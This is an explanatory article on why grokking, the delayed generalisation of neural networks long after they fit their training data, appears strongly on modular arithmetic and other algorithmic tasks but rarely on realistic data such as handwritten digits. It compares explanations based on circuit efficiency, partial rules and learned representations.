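# Why grokking is stronger on algorithmic datasets than on realistic ones

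## What grokking is and where it was first seen

Grokking is a delay in the training of a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only much later, with no new data. In most machine learning, performance on training and unseen examples improves more or less together. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022 and named it after "grok", a verb invented by the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein that means to understand something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it. They found it on small tables of arithmetic, where it is still strongest. On images, text and molecules, the delay is weak or absent unless an experimenter alters the training procedure to produce it.

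### Terms

Researchers randomly split a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, into a training set and a test set. During training, the network adjusts its numerical weights to fit the training set. Researchers use the test set, which many papers call the "validation set", only to check whether what the network has learned carries over to new cases. One adjustment of the weights is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

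Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network ranks the right answer first. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over examples. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, a network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 possible answers has a loss of about 4.7 and an accuracy below 1%. If it later puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer for each example, its accuracy stays below 1% but its loss rises well above 4.7.

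A network overfits when it does well on the training set and badly on the test set. In the extreme case, it memorises the training set, so its weights fit each example individually and don't help with examples outside it.

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and it measures their overall size. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. The initialisation scale is the factor applied to the software's default random starting weights, so a scale of 1 leaves them unchanged.

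### The discovery

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident, after leaving a training run going longer than planned. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in 2022 that a colleague had gone on holiday and forgotten about the run. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards had left some of their experiments going for days instead of hours. The networks had long since memorised the sums in the training set, and by the time the researchers came back, the networks could also do sums that were not in it.

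Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, then studied the effect on a dozen tasks. Each task was a table for a binary operation, a rule that takes two elements a and b and returns a third, c. Most of the rules were arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and the others combined permutations of five objects. The network was trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest. Every element was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 was therefore the same task for the network as adding numbers modulo 96, with the symbols renamed.

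The network was a small transformer, the architecture on which language models are built, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. In the best-known run, it learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted the training set almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay for this run and allowed ten times the usual number of training steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

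The length of the delay depended heavily on the training fraction, the share of the table used for training. On one of the permutation tasks, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over five points. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In ordinary learning, a smaller training set leaves the network permanently worse, but here the network eventually became just as good.

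With plenty of data, the delay shrank and the training and test curves moved more closely together. Power and colleagues found the dramatic delays near the smallest training set from which the network could generalise within the training time allowed. The network failed to generalise on some rules, including x³ + xy² + y, one of the more complicated polynomials, where it only memorised its training examples even when they covered 95% of the table.

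### The running example: addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of grokking in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training, about 3,831, and the remaining 8,900 or so for testing. The network processed the whole training set at every step, so each epoch was one step, and strong weight decay shrank each weight by a thousandth per step. The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only at around epoch 10,000.

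Grokking occurs in this example only within a fairly narrow range of settings. Nanda and colleagues saw a delay before generalisation when the training set held 30 to 50% of the pairs, and the delay was longer with fewer pairs. With 60% or more the network generalised at once, and with 10 or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Changing the modulus had a similar effect, since a larger modulus means a larger table. With a modulus of 401 and 30% of the pairs, there was no delay at any of six weight decay settings. With a modulus of 53, the network never generalised under the original weight decay but grokked when weight decay was five times stronger. With a modulus of 113, and without weight decay or some substitute for it, the network memorised the training pairs but did not generalise. By contrast, the network in Power and colleagues' division run generalised without weight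 decay, which is an early sign that the training recipe matters.

When the network finally generalises, it has learned to do addition by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is a whole number, and records the sine and cosine of that angle. Its middle layers combine the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which amounts to rotating one point by the angle of the other. The last layer then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14,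 35, 41, 42 and 52). When they deleted those five from its outputs, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted everything else, test loss improved by 70%. Researchers call this a Fourier solution, after the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same waves in simpler two-layer networks, where each neuron settles on one frequency and the random starting weights determine which. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at MIT recognised only about 40% of the algorithms its networks learned for modular arithmetic as variants of two circular methods, and could not decipher the rest. So the Fourier solution is the best-understood generalising solution to this task, but not the only one.

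In this example, the network changed steadily during the long plateau in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network would use, so they could look for them earlier in training. The network did not use them up to epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on the training set depended on them increasingly and its weights shrank, while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorising solution. Accuracy computed from the five frequencies alone was higher than the network's actual accuracy, which suggests that leftover memorisation was interfering with a solution the network had already learned. In four repeat runs from other random starts, memorisation again finished by about epoch 1,400, but the later stages came at different times.

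### Two uses of the word

Researchers use "grokking" in two senses, and some of their disagreements come from confusing them. In the original sense, a network suddenly gets much better on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training set. The broader sense covers any large, sudden improvement on unseen examples, whenever it happens. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry realise partway through that Kaarel has been using the original sense and Dmitry the broader one. Dmitry prefers the broader sense because learning the general rule looks much the same inside the network whether it happens before or after memorisation is complete. In most of the networks Dmitry had studied, the sudden improvement came before training accuracy passed 50%, so it would not count as grokking in the original sense.

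From here on, grokking means that a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. A network can improve suddenly without grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained one on five-digit addition, with fresh random sums at every step, and its loss fell in abrupt drops as it learned one digit of the answer after another. It did not grok, because almost every sum was new to it and so training loss and test loss fell together. A second network, trained on only 700 fixed sums, did grok, with its test loss falling well after its training loss.

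The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formally defines a run as grokking if it reaches near-perfect training accuracy at one time and near-perfect test accuracy only much later. This definition still needs numbers for "near-perfect" and "much later". In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measure the delay as the number of epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy, or as zero if test accuracy reaches its threshold first. They set the test threshold lower to avoid counting runs as grokking when they hover just above 98% for many epochs. By this measure, arithmetic does not always produce a delay. On modular division, their smallest successful transformers generalised immediately, including some that had ample room to memorise the training set.

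Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that researchers tend to consider a run more "grokking-like" when test performance improves long after training performance, but also when training performance is near perfect and test performance jumps abruptly. The abruptness may partly reflect the use of accuracy as the measure. Accuracy gives no credit when the correct answer is nearly ranked first, so it can jump while the underlying probabilities change gradually, and the same runs often look less remarkable in plots of loss. The delay between the training and test curves is a more robust feature, and its variation across kinds of data is the most puzzling.

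### The puzzle

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, ask why standard initialisation leads to grokking on algorithmic datasets, which are generated by an exact rule, but not on ordinary ones. Their main comparison is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A network that starts from the default weights reaches low error on both the training and test sets, with no plateau before the test error falls. They obtained a delay on MNIST only after cutting the training set to 1,000 images and enlarging the starting weights. The digit and arithmetic networks share a default initialisation scale, but they differ in architecture, loss function and amount of data, and any of these differences could contribute to the contrast.

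The contrast between algorithmic and realistic datasets has largely held up. In mid-2025, Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Researchers are also still studying the delay itself. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) opens with the question of what determines it, and warns that similar-looking curves can have different causes.

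Three explanations have been proposed for the difference between datasets. One is that arithmetic has no partly correct rules to learn, so memorising is the easiest solution until the network has the whole rule. Rohin Shah suggested a version of this in a comment on Pope's essay *Hypothesis* (2022), guessing that such tasks might have "only two solutions". Liu and colleagues instead point to representations, the vectors a network uses internally to encode its inputs. On arithmetic, a bad representation gives chance accuracy and a good one gives 100%, whereas on handwritten digits the two give about 95% and 100%. The third explanation gives more weight to the training settings than to the data. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) supports it by proving that grokking occurs even in a simple linear model and that the choice of training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

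## The first view: memorising is the cheapest solution when features are hard to learn

A network can fit its training set by memorising the examples one at a time or by learning the rule behind them. On the first view, grokking happens when no solution between these two is useful. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took this view in reply to Pope, who had argued that training builds general solutions out of narrow ones. In Pope's account, the network first forms small circuits, parts that each carry out one computation and handle only a few examples. Training on each example strengthens the circuits that handle it, so the more general circuits grow stronger and gradually absorb the narrow ones.

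Shah agreed that most networks probably learn this way, which would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly. Grokking would then be an exception that occurs when a few narrow circuits cannot combine into a slightly more general one, so the network has to go straight from memorising to the true rule. Abstract arithmetic seemed to Shah to be such a case, whereas images and language offer far more features to build on.

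A feature here is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the answer. The middle of a handwritten 0 is usually blank and the middle of a handwritten 1 is usually inked, so even a small patch of pixels allows a better guess than chance. This is true of both training and unseen images, so a network that learns such features improves on both together. In addition modulo 113, by contrast, neither number helps to predict the answer without the other. If the first number is 40 and the second is unknown, all 113 answers are equally likely.

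### Why a rule starts slowly

Memorising one example takes little coordination. Kaarel and Dmitry describe each memorised example as a tiny circuit with an effective dimension of about one, meaning the network has to get roughly one adjustable quantity right. In a network with many more weights than examples, the weight changes that fit different examples point in nearly unrelated directions, so training can make them all at once with little interference. Dmitry adds that when there are many possible answers, early training mostly raises the right answer's score on each example. An untrained network gives each of the 113 answers a probability of about 1/113. At that point, slightly raising the right answer's score lowers the loss 112 times as much as lowering any one wrong answer's score by the same amount.

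The parts of a rule depend on one another. To add by rotation, the network needs waves that encode the inputs, a middle layer that multiplies them and a last layer that reads off the sum. Nanda and colleagues use this dependence to explain grokking informally. While all the parts are rough, improving any one barely lowers the loss, so training changes them slowly. As each part improves, the others become more useful, and the whole rule then forms quickly.

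Their clearest example is a two-part circuit that language models use to continue repeated passages. One part records which word came before each word, and the other finds an earlier copy of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. When the text is random apart from the repeated passage, the first part is useless without the second, yet networks learn both. Nanda and colleagues think this is most likely because the random starting weights already contain weak versions of both parts, which training then strengthens.

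Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) reproduced the slow start in a simulation with two lookup tables in place of a network, described in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. The generalising table holds the right answer to every example. The memorising table holds the right answers to the training examples and confident wrong answers to the rest. The simulation multiplies each table's scores by an adjustable strength, then adds the results. Each strength is the product of two numbers, u and v. Training changes u at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u, so a strength grows slowly while both are small. For both tables u starts at 0, but v starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising one.

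With a constant push g towards higher scores and no weight decay, a strength would grow as ½v₀² sinh(2gt), where v₀ is the starting value of v and t is time. The memorising strength would reach 1 when gt is about 0.7, and the generalising strength would reach 1 when gt is about 6, roughly eight times later. In the full simulation, the push weakens because memorising lowers the training loss, which leaves less to gain from the generalising table. That table does not grow significantly until about step 2,500.

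The simulation shows that a slow start is enough to produce a delay, but Varma and colleagues set the slow start by hand. They list as an open question why real networks learn the rule more slowly. Shah's argument about features is one possible answer.

### Two meanings of "cheap"

"Cheapest" can mean that training reaches a solution soonest, or that the solution needs the smallest weight norm to achieve a given training loss. On the arithmetic tasks where networks grok, memorising is cheapest only in the first sense. The generalising solution has a smaller weight norm at the same training loss. Nanda and colleagues point out that the comparison has to hold the training loss fixed, because any network can lower its loss further by enlarging its weights and so becoming more confident.

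Grokking depends on this mismatch, as Varma and colleagues showed by changing one setting of their simulation at a time. In the version that grokked, the generalising table started slowly but needed half the norm of the memorising one. When they made it need twice the norm instead, memorising was both faster and lower in norm, so it persisted and test loss never fell. When they let both tables grow at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay.

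### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores for a small weight norm. They treat training as lowering the sum of two terms:

loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. The loss never reaches zero, even when every training answer is right. With 113 possible answers, the loss is about 0.005 if the right one scores 10 points above all the others, and about 0.00003 if it scores 15 points above them. Training therefore keeps widening this lead until the drop in loss no longer outweighs the added penalty on larger weights.

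Suppose that a network contains both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces higher scores with the same norm. Even after the network fits every training example, training can lower the sum by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy rises once the generalising circuit dominates.

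Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. When an example is added, a circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer, but a memorising circuit needs extra norm to store the new association. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule's efficiency stays constant. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient.

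The two efficiencies are equal at the critical dataset size. Above it, the network should eventually switch to the rule, and well below it the network should go on memorising. The strength of weight decay should affect how long the switch takes but not the critical size, which depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits. Nanda and colleagues had already argued informally that the complexity of memorising grows with the amount of data while the complexity of the rule does not, so the two must cross. Varma and colleagues turned this idea into testable predictions.

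They first measured efficiency, using addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random answers, which follow no rule. For networks that only generalised, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the runs in which the rotation method produced more than 95% of the output. The norm needed for a given score rose with the size of the training set in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. The random starting weights also made a large difference, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

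The theory also implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table and then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the dataset size at which the collapse came. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and weight decay had similarly little effect on most of these. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the difficulty of finding the rule cannot explain why networks that had already found it went back to memorising.

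Near the critical size, the two circuits might balance, and test accuracy would then rise late but stop partway. The theory allows this "semi-grokking" but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and in the example they show, test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others paused partway before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

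Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the table, or about 2,550 pairs. Varma and colleagues trained almost the same network on fewer pairs and saw full generalisation after millions of epochs, so the 20% runs probably had enough data but too little time.

The critical size is less definite than the theory implies. Some networks first trained on the full table kept about 70% test accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

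Shah later said the team had also tried to derive quantitative predictions from the theory, and that these had largely failed. For example, they had expected a circuit's scores to grow as a fixed power of its weight norm, as in their simulation, but nearly all their measurements seemed to contradict this. The theory has correctly predicted which way a network will move when the amount of data changes, but it cannot yet predict the critical dataset size or the length of the delay.

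This view also relies on weight decay, although Power and colleagues' network grokked modular division without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training already weakly favours the generalising circuit, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. That would explain why removing weight decay slows grokking but doesn't always prevent it. Efficiency alone doesn't account for Dmitry's report that networks for modular addition often generalised without weight decay, usually before they had finished memorising, and that the step size and the method of updating the weights mattered a great deal.

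*To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that memorising and generalising circuits can coexist. The researchers trained networks on modular arithmetic after corrupting a share of the training answers. The networks could memorise all the wrong answers and still get every unseen example right. The researchers could also identify the memorising neurons, and removing them lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples and raised it on the others.

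With weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks first grokked and then lost the wrong answers they had memorised. If 10% of the training answers were wrong, training accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. In ordinary grokking, the rule makes the memorised associations redundant, so removing them doesn't reduce training accuracy, but here they were needed to fit the corrupted examples. The efficiency account would predict this loss, since each memorised exception adds to the weight norm and helps with only one example.

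### Timing the two processes

Efficiency determines which solution a network ends up with, but the delay before it generalises depends on how quickly it learns each one. Song and Ye measured the speeds of memorising and generalising separately, using modular division with half of the table for training. To time memorising, they replaced the answers with random ones and counted the epochs until the network reached 99% training accuracy. To time generalising, they restored the true answers and counted the epochs to 99% test accuracy. They repeated this for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139 and for transformers of many sizes, with ten random starts for each combination.

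An earlier paper, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), had used random answers to show that larger networks can memorise more of the table. Song and Ye found that larger networks also memorise faster. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill. It was about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, which is about 37 epochs when f is 10% and about 3,100 when f is 50%.

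Larger networks also generalised faster, but size had less effect on generalising than on memorising. The smallest successful networks showed no delay because they learned the rule before they finished memorising. Larger networks memorised first and then grokked. Across the ten moduli, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking became consistent. Grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than this crossing point. The crossing point also gave better predictions than storage capacity alone, so a network groks only if it has room to memorise and does so quickly enough.

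Larger moduli mean larger tables, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye predicted from their fitted curves that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The study supports the first view's claim about speed, but only within arithmetic. The gap between the crossing point and the start of grokking also varied with the training settings, and the measured generalising times may include some time spent memorising.

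In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No varied the amount of data instead. They trained transformers to fill in a 6 × 6 table that scores the ways of aligning two five-letter DNA strings. In one experiment they ended each answer with four random bits, which the network could only memorise. With little data, the network learned the training tables and their random bits at about the same pace and failed on unseen tables. With more data, the random bits took longer to memorise than before, and the network fitted the tables first, although the tables were much longer than the strings of bits.

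Early in training, the gap between accuracy on the training tables and accuracy on their random bits roughly equalled accuracy on unseen tables. This suggests that the network was already using a partial rule to fit some of the training set while memorising the rest. According to the first view, networks trained on images do the same from the start.

### How much there is to memorise

None of this shows that memorising requires less storage on arithmetic than on images. Picking out one of V equally likely answers takes log₂V bits, so memorising n random answers takes n log₂V bits. Song and Ye use this to measure how much a network has to store. The table below applies this measure to the running example and to the handwritten digits that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used.

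| Training set | Examples | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, 30% of the table | 3,831 | 113 | 6.8 | about 26,000 |
| Handwritten digits, reduced set | 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 | about 3,300 |
| Handwritten digits, full set | 60,000 | 10 | 3.3 | about 199,000 |

The reduced set of 1,000 digits takes about an eighth as many bits to memorise as the sums. If data grokked because it took few bits to memorise, the reduced set should grok more readily than addition does. But Liu and colleagues saw a delay only after they enlarged the starting weights as well as cutting the training set. The full set of digits takes more bits to memorise than the sums, which might have explained why it doesn't grok, but that explanation fails for the reduced set.

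The argument therefore has to rest on how hard the alternative to memorising is to learn. The totals in the table assume that the answers follow no pattern, but on digits even a simple pattern removes most of what the network has to memorise. If a few simple features classify 900 of the 1,000 digits correctly, the network needs only about 780 bits to record which 100 are exceptions and what their answers are. The same features also work on new images. On addition, the network still has to memorise almost all of the 26,000 bits until it has learned a working rule.

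It is therefore more accurate to call memorising the quickest solution when no partly correct rule is available. "Cheapest" is misleading because memorising 3,831 sums takes a lot of information and more weight norm than the rule does. The network memorises first because the rule barely reduces the loss until its parts work together.

### Does the supply of partly correct rules matter?

So and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule sets its next value from the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. The network received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. They compared three exact rules, using the same format and training settings for each. The rules differ in how much a network can predict from only some of the three inputs.

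Under Rule 110, the most informative single input removes about 9% of the uncertainty about a cell's next value, and the best pair removes 75%. Under Rule 90, the next value is 1 if the two neighbours differ and 0 if they match, so knowing only one neighbour gives no information about it. This is addition modulo 2, and it lacks partial clues for the same reason that addition modulo 113 does. Rule 150 adds all three inputs modulo 2, so even two of them together give no information about the next value.

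The networks learned Rule 110 quickly, and with enough data they improved on training and unseen rows at about the same pace. On Rule 90 they showed the delay typical of grokking when the training set was small. On Rule 150 they could fit a small training set but rarely generalised in the time allowed. All three datasets are algorithmic, so a dataset being algorithmic does not by itself determine whether a network groks.

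Next, So and colleagues added partial clues to Rule 90 by training only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. When most cells are 1, the next value is more often 0, and one neighbour's value helps predict it. With larger training sets, these networks needed far fewer steps to reach 98% accuracy on ordinary rows. This is the best direct evidence that partial clues help a network find the full rule. However, it is evidence about the time taken to learn the rule, not the delay after memorising, which had already nearly vanished at those dataset sizes.

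Shah's comment on Pope's essay also offered a rival explanation, that the time before grokking might grow exponentially with the complexity of the task. If so, simple mathematics would be the only setting where anyone had trained a network long enough to see it. Varma and colleagues' runs of many millions of epochs show that ordinary training times can be too short to reveal late generalisation. But complexity alone doesn't explain the results on cellular automata, where networks learned Rule 110 more easily than Rule 90 even though Rule 110 depends on three inputs and Rule 90 on two. Complexity may still matter where partial clues are missing, since Rule 150 was harder than Rule 90. The explanation fits images less well, because networks already do well on unseen digits early in training, so there is little room for a late jump.

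Shah's guess that arithmetic has "only two solutions" is too strong. In the same thread, Tom Lieberum reported a network that scored nearly 50% on unseen modular sums when it finished fitting the training set. Shah pointed out that a network could do about that well by learning only that a + b equals b + a. This partial rule helps only when the training set contains the same pair in the opposite order, as it does for about 30% of unseen pairs in the running example.

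Partial solutions don't always prevent grokking, either. Nanda and colleagues gave a network sequences of numbers from 0 to 19, in which exactly one number was 10 or more, and trained it to output that number. The network can learn the ten possible answers separately, and each one it learns also works on unseen sequences. It still grokked when trained on 512 examples. Partial solutions may need to be easy to learn, as well as useful, to prevent delayed generalisation.

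Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation depends on having no circuits between the memorising and the generalising ones. They expect realistic tasks to involve many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, but they did not measure this. They also expect that tasks such as recognising digits have an efficient generalising solution, which networks normally learn too quickly for a delay to appear. Enlarging the starting weights would then produce grokking by making that solution slower to learn. They think the rule in arithmetic tasks is slow to learn for some reason other than large starting weights.

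## The second view: arithmetic depends more on learned representations

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue that, on any dataset, a network whose weights are too large can fit its training set without generalising. Weight decay may then take a long time to shrink the weights to a size at which the network generalises. In their account, networks trained on arithmetic reach this state even from ordinary starting weights, because they begin with a poor representation of the numbers and need large weights to fit the training set with it. They generalise only once they have a better representation. Images already come in a usable form, so a network can start to generalise while it is still fitting them.

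### Training loss like an L, test loss like a U

Liu and colleagues define the reduced loss as the lowest training loss that a network can reach at a given weight norm. One can picture a network's weights as a single arrow with one coordinate for each weight. The length of the arrow is the weight norm, and its direction records the proportions between the weights. To find the reduced loss, one fixes the length and searches over directions:

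reduced training loss at w = lowest training loss among all weights of norm w

They trained the network as usual but rescaled its weights to the chosen norm after every step. The reduced test loss is the test loss of the resulting network, not the lowest test loss possible at that norm, because training uses only the training examples.

Their simplest case was a small student network that learned to imitate a teacher network of the same shape. The teacher had random weights at the standard scale and supplied the answers to 100 training inputs and 100 test inputs. When the student's norm was below the standard scale, its training loss was high because its weights were too small to reproduce the teacher's outputs. At or above that scale, training loss stayed close to zero. Increasing the norm should never make the best fit worse, since the extra norm can go into weights that don't affect the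 output. The plot of training loss against norm therefore falls and then stays flat, like an L.

Test loss also falls at first, but it rises again when the norm goes above the standard scale. A network with large weights can fit 100 examples in many ways, and most of them give different outputs from the teacher on other inputs. The test loss curve is therefore U-shaped, with its minimum near the teacher's own scale. Liu and colleagues write w_c for the norm at this minimum and call the range around it the "Goldilocks zone". Above this zone, training loss is low and test loss is high, as in a network that has memorised. They describe the U shape as common in experiments but not proved to hold everywhere.

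### How long the delay should last

Suppose that a network starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c. It soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training loss is then almost flat, so its gradient hardly moves the weights. If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing still changing the norm, the norm shrinks exponentially:

w(t) = w₀ e^(−γt)

The network reaches the Goldilocks zone when w(t) = w_c, which gives

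t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Time t here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. The number of steps is therefore ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ).

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues started the student at twice the standard scale, so w₀/w_c was about 2, and used a learning rate of 0.0003. With weight decay γ = 0.03, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction of 0.0003 × 0.03, or nine millionths, so halving them takes 0.693/0.000009, or about 77,000 steps. With γ = 1, it takes about 2,300. Consistent with these estimates, the student in their 100,000-step runs generalised late with γ = 0.03, much sooner with γ = 1, and not at all without weight decay. When it started at half the standard scale, it generalised quickly regardless of weight decay.

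This arithmetic assumes decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly, rather than a penalty on large weights added to the loss. Liu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient and would rescale such a penalty too. With a penalty, the speed of shrinking would therefore hardly depend on γ once the training loss was flat. They found that the speed did depend on γ. Across values of γ from 0.03 to 1, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy stayed the same.

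They repeated the check on two harder tasks. For a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the inverse relation held over roughly a hundredfold range of γ, although some random starts were consistently slower than others. For handwritten digits, with 1,000 images and starting weights nine times the standard size, it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training, and with weaker decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts, perhaps because the training method itself favours simpler solutions.

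Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested a similar formula in 293 runs, most of them on modular addition, training on half of the table. At a modulus of 97, the norm fell by a factor of about 3.6 between memorising and generalising. With their learning rate of 0.001 and γ = 1, the formula gives a delay of about 1,300 steps, and the average was 1,000. When they cut γ to 0.1, the total time to generalise, including the time spent memorising, grew sixfold instead of tenfold, but their averages imply that the delay alone grew about twelvefold. At γ = 0.01, no network generalised within 15,000 steps, as expected if generalising took around 100,000.

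The formula fails badly on the running example. Nanda and colleagues' network took about 8,600 epochs to go from memorising to generalising. Weight decay of a thousandth per epoch, if unopposed, would have shrunk the weights more than 5,000-fold in that time. The training loss must have counteracted the decay for most of the delay, and the formula leaves out what the network was doing meanwhile. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the network was improving its representation.

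### How training builds a good representation

This part of the account comes from an earlier paper by some of the same authors. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) built a toy network for ordinary (non-modular) addition. The network assigns each number k a vector E_k, adds the two inputs' vectors and passes the sum to a decoder, which turns it into an answer. Training adjusts both the vectors and the decoder.

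Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the vectors satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it answers 14 to 5 + 9 without having seen it. The four vectors then form a parallelogram, and each such parallelogram lets the network use the answer to one sum for another. Accuracy predicted by counting these parallelograms closely matched the accuracy of the trained networks.

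Training can create parallelograms when two training sums share an answer. If the decoder fits both sums and never gives the same output for two different inputs, the two inputs must be equal. Each such pair of sums adds an equation the vectors must satisfy. With enough equations, the only solution is an evenly spaced line, E_k = a + kb, and the network can then add every pair correctly. With too few, other arrangements also satisfy the equations, so the vectors need not form that line. For the numbers 0 to 9, which give 55 different sums, the predicted threshold is about 40% of the sums. The trained networks showed a sharp change at about the same point.

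The theory also estimates how long the straight line takes to form. It replaces the training loss with an "effective loss", the average squared mismatch between training sums that share an answer, scaled by the overall size of the vectors. As training reduces this loss, the departures from a straight line shrink exponentially, each at its own rate. The slowest rate, λ₃, determines the total time. The slowest departure takes about 1/(ηλ₃) steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7, and the line takes about three times as long to form. λ₃ is usually zero below the data threshold and grows with the amount of data above it, which would explain why grokking takes longer with less data. The estimates matched real training times only qualitatively, partly because the theory leaves out the decoder's learning.

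In the earlier paper's toy network, the vectors and the decoder had separate learning rates. When the decoder learned fast and the vectors slowly, the network memorised and never generalised within 100,000 steps. When the vectors learned somewhat faster than the decoder, it generalised with little delay. Grokking appeared between these two outcomes. This is direct evidence that, in the toy network, the delay depends on how quickly the representation improves relative to the rest of the network. The evidence is weaker for a transformer learning addition modulo 53, because it is only a correlation in time. The transformer's vectors showed no visible order while it was memorising, and they formed a circle as test accuracy became perfect.

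### Why ordinary starting weights are too large for arithmetic

A good representation greatly reduces the number of cases the decoder has to learn. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced on a line, all pairs with the same total give the decoder the same input, so it receives only 225 distinct inputs. If the numbers have random positions, nearly all of the 6,441 unordered pairs give different inputs, and the decoder has to learn each training pair separately. In general, for p numbers, the decoder has to handle on the order of p cases with a good representation and p² with a random one.

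Varma and colleagues' measurements confirm that a network needs a larger weight norm to learn more separate cases. A poor representation leaves more separate cases to learn, so its w_c is higher than that of a good one. Liu and colleagues argue that standard initialisation gives a norm that suits the random representation a network starts with but is too large once the representation is good. On digits, however, the standard starting norm is no larger than w_c.

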